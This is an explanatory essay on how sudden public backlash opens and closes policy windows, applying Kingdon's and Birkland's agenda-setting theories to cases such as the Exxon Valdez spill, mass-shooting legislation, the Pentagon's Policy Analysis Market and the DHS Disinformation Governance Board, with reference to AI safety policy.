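# How Sudden Public Backlash Opens and Closes Windows for AI Safety Policy

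## How issues reach the government's agenda and leave it

Agenda setting is the process by which a few problems get a government's serious attention while most do not. Political scientists study it because a legislature can work on only a handful of matters at once, and a proposal that nobody in office is considering will not become law, whatever its merits. Sudden public backlash, a fast and hostile public reaction, is one of the things that shift this attention. After a scandal or an accident, a bill that has sat in committee for a decade may pass, or a program that had drawn little notice may end within a day.

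AI safety policy, the laws and institutions that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is young and unusually exposed to swings in public attention. California's governor vetoed a bill on the most capable AI models in 2024 and signed a successor in 2025. The concepts used to explain reversals like this one come from older fights over nuclear power, oil spills, airline security and guns.

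### Kingdon's three streams

The usual starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model, an earlier theory of how organizations decide, in which problems, solutions and people circulate separately and meet partly by chance. Kingdon described advocates who already had a solution and were looking for a problem to attach it to, the reverse of the order most people imagine.

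*Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) describes the framework as scholars now use it, in which three streams run through the political system largely independently of one another.

- The problem stream carries conditions that people may come to see as problems. Officials notice them through indicators such as the unemployment rate, through feedback on existing programs, and through accidents and crises.
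- The policy stream carries solutions. Specialists propose, criticize and recombine ideas, often for years, in a process that Kingdon called "softening up". The ideas that survive tend to be workable and affordable, to fit the specialists' values and to stand a chance of finding a majority.
- The politics stream covers who governs, how parties and interest groups line up, and the "national mood", which is public opinion as officials perceive it.

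A worked-out proposal advances when someone connects it to a problem that policymakers believe deserves action and to at least one elected leader willing to fight for it. Kingdon called the person who makes these connections a policy entrepreneur, and he called the short period when they are unusually likely to succeed a policy window. Even when all three elements exist, the proposal may not advance until a window opens. A window can open only in the problem stream, when an indicator worsens or a disaster strikes, or in the politics stream, when there is an election or a swing in the national mood. A better solution does not open a window, but it can be prepared in advance.

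The framework also assumes that officials often do not know what they want. They have little time, and most events allow more than one reasonable interpretation. Herweg and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from uncertainty, which more data reduces. No amount of data can settle whether COVID-19 was mainly a public health, civil rights or economic issue. This gives an opening to people who offer an interpretation of the event and a solution that fits it.

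Hudson's *Policy Windows* collects passages from the literature, including one that distinguishes recurrent windows, such as elections and budget negotiations, from episodic ones, which a court ruling or natural catastrophe may force open. Kingdon compared policy windows to a space launch, where a crew that misses the moment has to wait until the alignment is right again. A summary of Kingdon's book reproduced by the Commons Library lists several reasons windows close: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. In the last case, advocates who agree about the problem lose their chance because they cannot agree on a text. The first reason implies that passing a weak law can close the window for a stronger one.

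Kingdon explained how a subject gets taken seriously but said less about how it becomes law. *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) addressed this by splitting the window in two. In the agenda window, entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, a political entrepreneur, who holds office, collects votes for the proposal through package deals and concessions, and veto powers and party numbers weigh heavily. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé's 2026 report for the Brookings Institution, explains this split and describes a 2024 revision by Øvald, in which the agenda window usually produces a commitment to act but not yet a finished proposal. An outraged legislature may therefore promise action within days and still have no bill text when the anger fades.

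### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon wrote that a disaster can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence". He called such a disaster a focusing event, but he used the term loosely, also applying it to a symbol that suddenly catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, wanted a definition he could measure, so he gave the term a stricter, five-part definition in *After Disaster* (1997). *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes it in full.

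- The event is sudden. Suddenness also affects blame, since officials who can call an event unforeseeable can present it as bad luck.
- It is relatively rare. Where accidents of a kind happen all the time, one more adds little that the specialists did not know.
- It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of harm to come. A near miss can qualify.
- The actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or "community of interest". A plane crash kills many people in one spot, and so it draws more attention than the larger number who die separately on the roads.
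- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Officials have no head start in which to settle on an account of what happened.

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media, yet they concluded that it was not a focusing event in this sense because experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it struck everywhere. They concede that the line is blurry. The 2014 Ebola epidemic also built up over months, but fast enough to affect the agenda much as a sudden disaster would.

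Birkland also uses the term *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. He looks for effects over the following two years. His main finding is that these events do not open policy windows by themselves. Their effects depend on the policy field in which they occur, as two American accidents show.

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off the coast of Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper reviewing the author's own work, describes how the two sides behaved between the spill and the law. Environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often than before the spill, and they named particular spills. Oil companies sent fewer witnesses, who talked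 about oil spills in general and avoided discussing the Exxon Valdez. Their caution made sense because television had shown oiled birds and sea mammals in a place most Americans considered untouched wilderness, and nobody could dispute what had caused the damage.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, ten years before the Exxon Valdez oil spill, was in some ways more frightening. A reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The nuclear industry was far more willing to discuss it in Congress than the oil industry later was to discuss the spill. Its witnesses argued that the accident was a kind of success because the backup systems had worked. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had settled into their positions years before, and the accident gave both sides material for their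 arguments. Birkland's later work, as Signé summarizes it, draws on this contrast to argue that an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. Comparing these two accidents cannot show which condition matters most, because they differed on nearly all of them.

By 2019 Birkland had come to doubt part of his original account, the assumption that an event draws attention to its causes and so narrows the argument. The attacks of September 11, 2001 did not narrow it. The hijackers had carried weapons through lax airport screening and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock, yet the first large result was the USA Patriot Act, a set of criminal-law changes, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work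 more than a year after them. The 1999 shooting at Columbine High School set off an even wider search for causes, among them guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress eventually legislated on two things within its power, harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security. In both cases the event created pressure to act, but ideas already in circulation and the limits of the deciding body mostly determined the action.

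### Policy images, monopolies and venues

Kingdon's framework explains moments of change better than the long periods of stability before and after them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed those periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, is named after the idea in evolutionary biology that species stay stable for long periods and then change quickly. Cairney's textbook chapter on the theory, *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), starts from the limits of attention, because decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore ninety-nine others. Small circles of officials and interest groups handle the neglected issues quietly and make few changes to policy on them.

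Such a circle has a policy monopoly, which rests on a policy image, the common understanding of a policy. In the standard example of an image, governments restrict tobacco when they see it as a health problem and support it when they see it as a source of jobs and tax revenue. Nuclear power had a policy monopoly after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress ran the field almost undisturbed, under an image of nuclear energy as cheap, clean and modern.

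Outsiders who cannot influence one venue can seek a friendlier one, which is called venue shopping. A venue is any body with the authority to decide a matter, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. Environmental groups that kept losing before a federal regulator turned to members of Congress who had never dealt with the subject, and in 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which also gave those groups better access to the courts. Changes in an issue's image and venue reinforce each other. A new description of the issue draws in new people, who take it to new venues, where officials see it differently again.

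Nuclear power followed this pattern. From the late 1960s, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns at licensing hearings, and by the 1970s critical articles had begun to outnumber favorable ones. In a passage that Birkland quotes, Baumgartner and Jones judged the civilian nuclear option "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974. Three Mile Island, the accident that many people still blame for killing the industry, came five years later and drew attention to a change that had already taken place.

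Image matters for AI as well. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media leads attention in Congress overall. When Schiff separated the topics, the public had this influence on the economic side of AI but not on its ethical side, even though members of Congress were paying more attention to ethics at the time.

How long public attention lasts is the subject of an older essay, "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), by Anthony Downs. He described an issue-attention cycle of five stages:

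1. Before the public notices, experts are already alarmed.
2. The public discovers the problem with alarm and expects a quick solution.
3. People realize what a solution would cost, in money or in changed habits.
4. Interest declines, and another issue reaches the second stage.
5. The problem remains, with only occasional bursts of attention.

The cycle can move slowly, as it did with nuclear power. Public enthusiasm in the 1940s brought the industry generous support, and about twenty years passed before people recognized the costs. Downs thought that the public rarely stays engaged long enough to solve a problem. Cairney contrasts this with Peters and Hogwood's (1985) finding that governments reorganize themselves most when public attention is high. Agencies that a government creates during the second stage remain after public interest fades, though they may not keep working as intended.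 Eric Patashnik studies this question under the heading of policy durability.

### Backlash against a harm, a program or its advocates

The effect of a backlash depends heavily on its target. In Birkland's oil spill case, people were angry about a harm, the spilled oil, and their anger helped those who had already wanted a spill law. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream opened the window, and the advantage went to advocates of new rules who had a proposal ready.

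In a backlash against a program, the public objects to something the government itself is doing or proposing. The turn against nuclear power was of this kind. It worked through a change in the policy image, or how the reactors were described, while the reactors themselves stayed the same. This kind of backlash also opens a window, but for people who want to stop something. They need much less preparation, because a single official may be able to cancel a program, while a new law requires a text and a majority. Established programs have some protection. Cairney notes that by the time opinion moved against nuclear power, the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily. A program in its first weeks lacks that protection.

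The third target is the advocates, whose funding, motives or past predictions become the story. The problem may still be real and the bill may still be sound, but people no longer listen to the person who was going to link the two. Agenda-setting theory addresses this only indirectly. Signé cites Åsa Knaggård's work on "problem brokers", people who persuade others that some condition is a public problem. Knaggård thinks they need assets including credibility, persistence and access to policymakers. A backlash against advocates undermines their credibility, and experiments with different speakers and frames can estimate how much that credibility matters.

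Rival groups often fight over what to blame for an event. After a mass shooting, for example, some people blame guns and others blame the rules that keep guns out of schools. The better-organized group has a fair chance of deciding what the public gets angry about.

### Tests on large samples

Most of the evidence so far comes from case studies, and scholars tend to choose cases in which the government acted. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply Kingdon's framework. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers use the framework's terms but define them differently. Two studies avoid the selection problem by examining every event of a given type, including those that led to no government action.

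Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, asked whether countries improve their disaster policies after suffering more or worse disasters. They studied 85 countries that had reported under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, in four rounds between 2007 and 2015. The researchers measured policy change as each country's average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011. For 2007–2011, they also took the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards from a global database, together with deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, so a value above 1 meant the period was worse than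 usual for that country.

About three quarters of the countries reported improvement, but the disasters did not explain it. Countries with worse spells of disasters tended to report slightly less progress, though the correlation was very weak, and it remained so after controlling for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Economic losses were 5.5 times their thirty-year average in Chile and 3.4 times in Japan, where the 2011 earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the sample, while Japan's did not change.

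The measure is crude. Governments graded themselves and nobody outside checked the grades, although Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that no money or penalty depended on them. The score also averages 22 activities, so a single strong statute like the Oil Pollution Act would barely change it. The result therefore does not show that disasters never produce laws, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the size of a disaster predicts the size of the response. Like Birkland, Nohrstedt and colleagues look for the explanation in how polarized the field is, how groups mobilize and what access they have to venues.

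Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, had sharper data: every firearm bill in every American state legislature from 1990 to 2014, which came to 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws. (The paper appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020.) They counted as a mass shooting an incident in which someone killed at least four people, outside gang, drug or other criminal activity, with at least three victims who were neither relatives nor partners of the shooter. There were 169. Because such shootings strike more or less at random, the authors could compare the states where one had occurred with all the others, before and after. Their model sets the expected number of bills in a state in a given year equal to

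exp(state effect + year effect + state trend + β × shooting in the previous year + controls),

so that exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change after a shooting.

Mass shootings provide strong evidence that focusing events move the agenda. A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings account for roughly 0.13 percent of American gun deaths, but one death in a mass shooting leads to as many new bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though this estimate is imprecise. Each additional hour of gun coverage on the evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills. The deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of deaths.

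Eight readers, who did not know the study's purpose, classified the enacted laws as loosening or tightening gun restrictions. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, a mass shooting increased the number of laws that loosened restrictions by 115 percent in the next year. (The published version reports 120 percent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*.) Under Democratic legislatures, there was no significant effect on laws in either direction. There was also no significant effect on tightening laws overall, except after shootings with ten or more deaths, and that result is based on only 11 cases. The readers disagreed about nearly half the laws, and the analysis of direction uses only the 37 percent that both readers of a law marked as clearly loosening or clearly tightening. Still, the effect on loosening laws is large,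 and it held up when each state was dropped in turn.

Mass shootings fit Birkland's definition almost perfectly, and the agenda window opened as his theory and Kingdon's predict. The party in power then determined what came through the decision window. Luca and colleagues think that Republicans in those years "owned" the gun issue, meaning that their voters cared about it more and were better organized. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Local enthusiasm for guns does not seem to explain the effect of party control, since the researchers' proxy for gun ownership made no significant difference.

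That advantage was temporary. The 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut led to the founding of Everytown for Gun Safety, with money from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The group helped to elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia, which then required background checks for all gun sales. In 2020, American states passed 42 laws that tightened gun controls and 14 that loosened them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Poliquin told the magazine that he expected advocates of stricter laws to be "ready to promote specific policies" at each new burst of news, unlike their predecessors.

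## The Policy Analysis Market: a Pentagon program cancelled in a day

The Policy Analysis Market was a planned online exchange for trading contracts on political and military events in the Middle East. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the Pentagon that pays for speculative research, funded it in the hope that the prices would work as forecasts. Two senators denounced the project on July 28, 2003, and the Pentagon dropped it the next day, about a month before the first trade. The market had harmed nobody, so the backlash was against the program itself, and it succeeded without a bill or a vote.

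### How the market was meant to work

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design PAM. In his online history, *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, he traces it to 2000, when Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to study prediction markets. People set up these exchanges for the information their prices provide. Earlier prediction markets had forecast elections, the weather and printer sales better than rival methods, and DARPA wanted to know whether they would work on its own problems. The program became known as FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. PAM was the part that a small company, Net Exchange, built with Hanson and other academics.

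The plan covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement for each quarter. The designers had wanted to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge afterwards how much instability had occurred, charged too much per country.

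A contract in such a market pays, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the price is 35 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 50 percent expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 20 percent sells, which pushes it down. If the two sides balance at 35 cents, the price is a rough estimate that the event has a 35 percent chance of happening, and the accuracy of that estimate is limited by the traders' information.

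PAM's designers also wanted forecasts of how one event would affect another. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the project's website that combines the question of whether Jordan's monarchy would be overthrown with the question of whether the Iraqi regime would still be in power after a month of war.

| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
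|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

From the 35-cent price alone, an analyst could infer that the king had about one chance in three of losing his throne. Dividing each joint price by the price of its condition would also show that he was mainly at risk from a long war in Iraq. The chance of an overthrow in Jordan was 60 percent (0.30 / 0.50) if the Iraqi regime survived and 10 percent (0.05 / 0.50) if it fell.

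A trader could bet directly on the 60 percent. She buys one contract on both events happening for 30 cents and sells six-tenths of a contract on the Iraqi regime's survival for 30 cents, so she pays nothing up front. If the regime falls, both contracts are worthless and she neither gains nor loses. If it survives, she owes 60 cents, and she collects a dollar if the king is also overthrown.

It was less certain whether enough people would trade. In an early trial, a dozen students using real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. In laboratory sessions, six traders used it to set 255 separate prices in five minutes, and it was the most accurate of the mechanisms tested. This kind of market maker loses money to its traders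 on average. The team had budgeted $50,000 for those losses, so it capped individual bets at a few tens of dollars.

The designers had considered running the market inside the government, but gave up because it was legally difficult to move money between agencies and no single agency was keen to take part. PAM would therefore be open to the public, and no customer in the intelligence services would rely on it.

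### July 28 to 31, 2003

In June the team began to publicize its website. Net Exchange president Charles Polk had put some colorful examples in the faint background of a sample screen, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and a missile attack by North Korea. According to Looney, assassinations were not on the official list of likely markets. But DARPA had told Congress in May that FutureMAP might help predict a biological attack on Israel. Registration for the first hundred testers was due to open on August 1.

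On Monday, July 28, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, two Democratic senators who had been looking for government waste, held a news conference and handed out pages from the PAM website. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan calls PAM a "betting parlor" and an "Internet casino". Wyden correctly explained that a trader might buy contracts on a prime minister's assassination at five cents each, see the price rise to fifty as others came to expect it, and collect a dollar on each if it happened. He added that anyone with a user name could join, including terrorists, because the site promised that DARPA would not know who the traders were.

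Reporters asked who would hold the money and who could take part, but the senators could not tell them. Wyden acknowledged that he was relying only on the website. He also said he had earlier written to DARPA to ask about its research, including this program, and had received no answer.

ABC's evening news carried the story that day, and the major newspapers had it on Tuesday morning. Time stamps in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a list of the coverage, show when later reports appeared. At 11:26 a.m. in Washington, Dow Jones reported that the Pentagon would abandon the plan. Its source was John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who was presiding over a hearing on the next Army chief of staff. According to CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003), Warner told the hearing that he had just telephoned the head of DARPA and that they had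 agreed to stop the project. Hillary Clinton, then a senator on the committee, called it "a futures market on death". At 12:19 p.m., Reuters reported the cancellation, citing Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense.

In *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), issued the same day, DARPA ended the small-business contract "for convenience", a standard clause that lets the government end a contract without alleging fault. The agency's stated reasons were technical: traders might leave once the authorities began using the prices to prevent attacks, and adversaries might manipulate the market. DARPA's director said it had reconsidered these difficulties "in light of the recent concerns". The notice did not dispute anything the senators had said.

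On Wednesday the newspapers turned to John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office ran the program. *The New York Times* headed its editorial "Poindexter's Follies". Reuters reported his departure at 4:34 p.m. on Thursday, July 31. (Hanson dates the resignation to the day before.)

### Why no defense came

The program's funding was already in danger. FutureMAP belonged to Poindexter's Information Awareness Office, whose best-known project, Total Information Awareness, had alarmed Congress over privacy. According to *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), from Senator Wyden's office, the Senate's defense spending bill gave no money to Total Information Awareness or any of its components, while the House bill funded them. Wyden was trying to influence the negotiations that would settle the difference, and PAM was the easiest part of the office to ridicule. DARPA's leaders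 had reason to give up a project that had cost $600,000 so far if it might help them keep the rest, though no document shows that they reasoned this way.

Poindexter was also a poor choice to explain the program, because he had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. FutureMAP was older than his appointment and came under his office only in 2002, and Hanson had never met him, but these facts didn't help once a headline had called him "Bush's Dr. Strangelove."

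PAM was also hard to explain briefly. "Betting on terror" fits in a headline, but an accurate account of conditional contracts takes several paragraphs. PAM had no settled policy image before July 28, so the first description most people heard came from the senators. Wyden treated the Pentagon's own phrase about market-based techniques for avoiding surprise as a disguise. On Tuesday the British site *The Register* led with "Kill a Middle East head of state, win prizes!"

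Hanson complains that DARPA said nothing, and that nobody in Congress asked the designers whether the accusations were true or whether they could cut the offending parts. DARPA did give a written statement, which CNN quoted, but it dwelt on the program's "major technical challenges and uncertainties" and hardly defended it. Warner came closer to defending the program. While ending it, he told the hearing that nobody had tried to keep it secret and that it followed a successful model. Other Republican senators told the Associated Press that they had known little about it.

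Economists were the people able to make the case for PAM, but their newspaper columns appeared two days after it was cancelled. Hal Varian's "A Good Idea With Bad Press" ran in *The New York Times* on July 31, the same day that Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz defended the idea in *The Washington Post*.

### The moral objection

Hanson calls the senators' charge false because PAM would not have offered contracts on individual terrorist attacks. That correction matters, but it is narrower than it seems. His own list of planned markets includes American military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism, so some traders would have made money because soldiers had died. DARPA's cancellation notice also described the research as a way to predict and so prevent terrorist attacks.

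Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another government opened a site for bets on the assassination of an American politician. The accuracy of the forecasts has no bearing on that question. A government that sponsors such a market officially invites people to profit from a killing. The king of Jordan, a U.S. ally, could have seen the price of a contract on his own overthrow on a site the Pentagon had paid for. Dorgan also said the market differed from ordinary futures in corn or wheat, which are useful to people who grow or buy those crops, because there was "no commodity here."

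Wyden thought that a person who knows of a coming attack should call the FBI. A market instead offers that person money for information they have a duty to report. He said that academic debate about predictive power "misses the central point", which was that betting on terrorism is wrong. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, added that traders who stood to gain from an event might bring it about.

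Daschle's worry is the easiest to answer. Looney notes that nobody could have made much under PAM's betting limits, and that a terrorist with money could already bet against airline shares. The limits don't answer Dorgan's objection, which applies to a bet of any size on a murder. A defender has to argue either that the lives a good forecast might save outweigh the offense, or that the market should exclude deaths. A version confined to economic growth, troop movements and changes of government would have kept most of PAM's research value and removed most of what offended people, but nobody had time to propose it.

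### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson later tried to measure whether the reporters who knew most about PAM liked it better. The blog post *terrorism futures* reproduces the abstract of his paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, which covers 396 articles. Independent raters scored how favorable each one was on a seven-point scale, according to a summary by the economics site Econlib (2005). Hanson then related the scores to six features that he took as signs of better information:

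- whether the article mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge
- how much time had passed since the uproar
- the article's length
- whether it was news or opinion
- the publication's prestige
- how often the publication appeared, with monthlies counting as better informed than dailies

All six predicted a more favorable article, and the effects were substantial and statistically significant. His regression predicts that a 2,000-word news article in a prestigious monthly, published a hundred days later and mentioning an insider, would give a solidly favorable impression.

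Hanson had designed the market he was studying. He did not score the articles himself, so any bias would lie in his choice of the six signs and how he interpreted them. Two of the signs look weak. The people with firsthand knowledge of PAM were mostly those building it, so a reporter who mentioned one had probably heard the arguments in its favor. And a writer who returns to a cancelled program months later may do so because he regrets the cancellation. One Econlib reader suggested more bluntly that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. Length and prestige are harder to dismiss. But a reporter who knew exactly how the contracts worked could still agree with Dorgan.

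Hanson's model describes writers like Looney, an economist at the Naval Postgraduate School, who was well informed and wrote at length months afterwards. He thought the critics had attacked markets that PAM would probably never have listed, but also that DARPA had oversold the theory behind PAM. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly sold shares in the company that had made the faulty part. But after the Columbia disaster in 2003, they sold shares in that company's successor just as sharply, although suspicion soon fell on foam from a fuel tank that another firm had made. Looney expected a market to do well on general conditions in a country and worse on imminent attacks, where hard information is scarce and emotion moves prices. He suggested a version restricted to government analysts and a few chosen outsiders.

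Others doubted that PAM could have opened at all. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, pointed out that PAM's website consisted of five static pages, although the exchange was due to go live in October. On Econlib, Hanson replied to a similar complaint that the team had tested prototype software in the laboratory and was a month from starting with its hundred users. Because the program was cancelled, nobody can know whether it would have opened.

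### Total Information Awareness

The larger project in Poindexter's office, Total Information Awareness, was a plan for computer systems that would search commercial databases, with records on millions of Americans, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Wyden had already won a law barring its use without the approval of Congress, and DARPA had changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name. On the day PAM was cancelled, Wyden called for an end to the whole program, and two months later Congress closed the office.

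Congress let DARPA keep a few of the office's projects, including work on translation and war games, although Hanson writes that all of its research was cancelled. A classified annex to the spending law also allowed some analysis tools to continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central pieces of Total Information Awareness had moved, under new code names, to a research office housed at the National Security Agency: the prototype that tied the data tools together and a program to help analysts anticipate attacks. Total Information Awareness, which touched the privacy of millions, had angered the public far more than PAM, a market with a hundred testers. Parts of it still survived because an agency wanted them and could take them out of public view, while PAM had no such agency.

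### The return of prediction markets

The intelligence agencies later revived the idea under other names and without real money. Around 2010 they set up a market for their own analysts, much as Looney had suggested. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, their counterpart to DARPA, began a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. A George Mason team that included Hanson entered a market with combined contracts like those planned for PAM. Its traders staked points instead of dollars, so nobody could profit from a coup, and there was no comparable outcry.

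Private exchanges continued to take real-money bets on such events. In 2003 the site Tradesports took bets on whether Saddam Hussein would be caught, which suggests that much of the anger at PAM was about who was running it. Kalshi and Polymarket later expanded such trading beyond anything PAM's designers had contemplated. In November 2025, according to 404 Media, an unauthorized edit to a think tank's map of the war in Ukraine showed a false Russian advance in Myrnohrad just before a Polymarket bet on the city was due to be settled.

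*Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the cases that followed. One Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro before American forces captured him in January 2026. Kalshi ran a market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader. When he was killed, it declined to pay those who had bet that he would, citing a rule that excluded death. Critics of PAM had warned that traders would never be sure of collecting on a catastrophe. Representative Mike Levin said in a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that over half a billion dollars had been wagered on the timing of American strikes on Iran alone.

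In 2003, pointing to the small stakes could answer Daschle's objection, but that defense does not work for a $400,000 win. The argument for the markets has barely changed. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called conflict markets a "complicated question" but defended them as a source of useful information, which was also DARPA's reason for building one.

Opponents have had more trouble stopping commercial prediction markets than they had stopping the Pentagon's research contract. Federal law already restricted contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, but it left the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, some discretion. In March 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the DEATH BETS Act to remove that discretion. The commission proposed its own limits in June (PYMNTS, *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market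 Bets*, 2026). By September, according to *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026), Congress had stalled even on safeguards that the platforms supported.

The Senate passed the act by voice vote on November 19, two weeks after elections in which Democrats won both chambers. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026) reports that senators first took it out of committee by unanimous consent. The act would ban contracts that refer to terrorism, assassination, war, American military operations or a person's death, as well as any whose outcome depends mainly on a death, whatever their wording. It applies only to exchanges and clearinghouses registered with the commission, so offshore sites could still offer the same bets. The House has not yet voted on it.

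## One program lost, one saved: the Disinformation Governance Board and the CVE vulnerability list

The Policy Analysis Market ended before anyone had traded on it, so nobody lost anything they were using. Two later programs of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suggest how much difference users can make. In 2022 the department paused its Disinformation Governance Board after about three weeks of public attack, and later abolished it. In 2025 the department came within hours of letting the contract for the CVE list of software flaws expire, then extended the contract after about a day of protest. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and infrastructure from hackers, held a seat on the Board and pays for the list.

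### What the Board's charter allowed

By 2021 several parts of DHS were already countering false information. Before the 2020 election, CISA had passed election officials' reports of false claims to social media companies and had run a website called Rumor Control. In September 2021 two senior officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, sent Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas a memo with three ways to organize this work:

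- Each agency could carry on by itself, under its own legal authority.
- A governance board could set minimum safeguards for all of them, on free speech and privacy among other things, and leave operations to the agencies.
- A coordinator could write the rules, coordinate the agencies' operations and serve as the main contact for the White House and other departments.

Silvers and Vinograd recommended the governance board in a memo to Mayorkas, and he agreed. The two wrote that the board would have no role in coordinating or overseeing operations, and that the department should not try to be "an all-purpose arbiter of truth". The memo became public because whistleblowers gave it and the board's charter to two Republican senators, who attached both to a letter to Mayorkas (Grassley and Hawley, 2022).

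The charter, dated February 24, 2022, gave the Board a somewhat larger role than the memo had proposed. Agencies still led operations, and nothing in the text let the Board order a company to delete a post or punish anyone for writing one. But the Board would "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" the department's efforts. It also became the contact point for the White House, other departments and private companies, a job the memo had split between the coordinator and the agencies. Agencies had to coordinate funding proposals with the Board, and their representatives had to make sure the agencies followed its decisions. When members could not agree, a majority decided.

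### Three weeks in the spring of 2022

DHS announced the Board in late April 2022, with Nina Jankowicz, a researcher who had written about Russian disinformation, as executive director. Critics soon compared it to the Ministry of Truth, the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On May 4 Mayorkas told a Senate committee that the Board was a working group that would develop guidelines and guardrails. Two weeks later he paused it, and Jankowicz resigned. She later cited death threats when she spoke about it.

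The Board's name made it much easier to attack. Inside the department, "governance" meant rules for the department's own staff, but an outsider would reasonably read "Disinformation Governance Board" as a board that governs what people say. Governments can rename a body and keep it, as the United States did with its AI Safety Institute in 2025, but Mayorkas paused the Board.

The charter could have settled part of the argument, but the senators released it only on June 7, nearly three weeks after the pause. In the meantime people argued about Jankowicz. Grassley and Hawley listed her old posts. In 2016 she spread the since-debunked claim that Donald Trump had a secret server for communicating with a Russian bank. She had also suggested treating a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son as a product of the Trump campaign, but major news organizations later verified material from it. The senators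 asked how the Board could have worked under a director who could not recognize disinformation herself.

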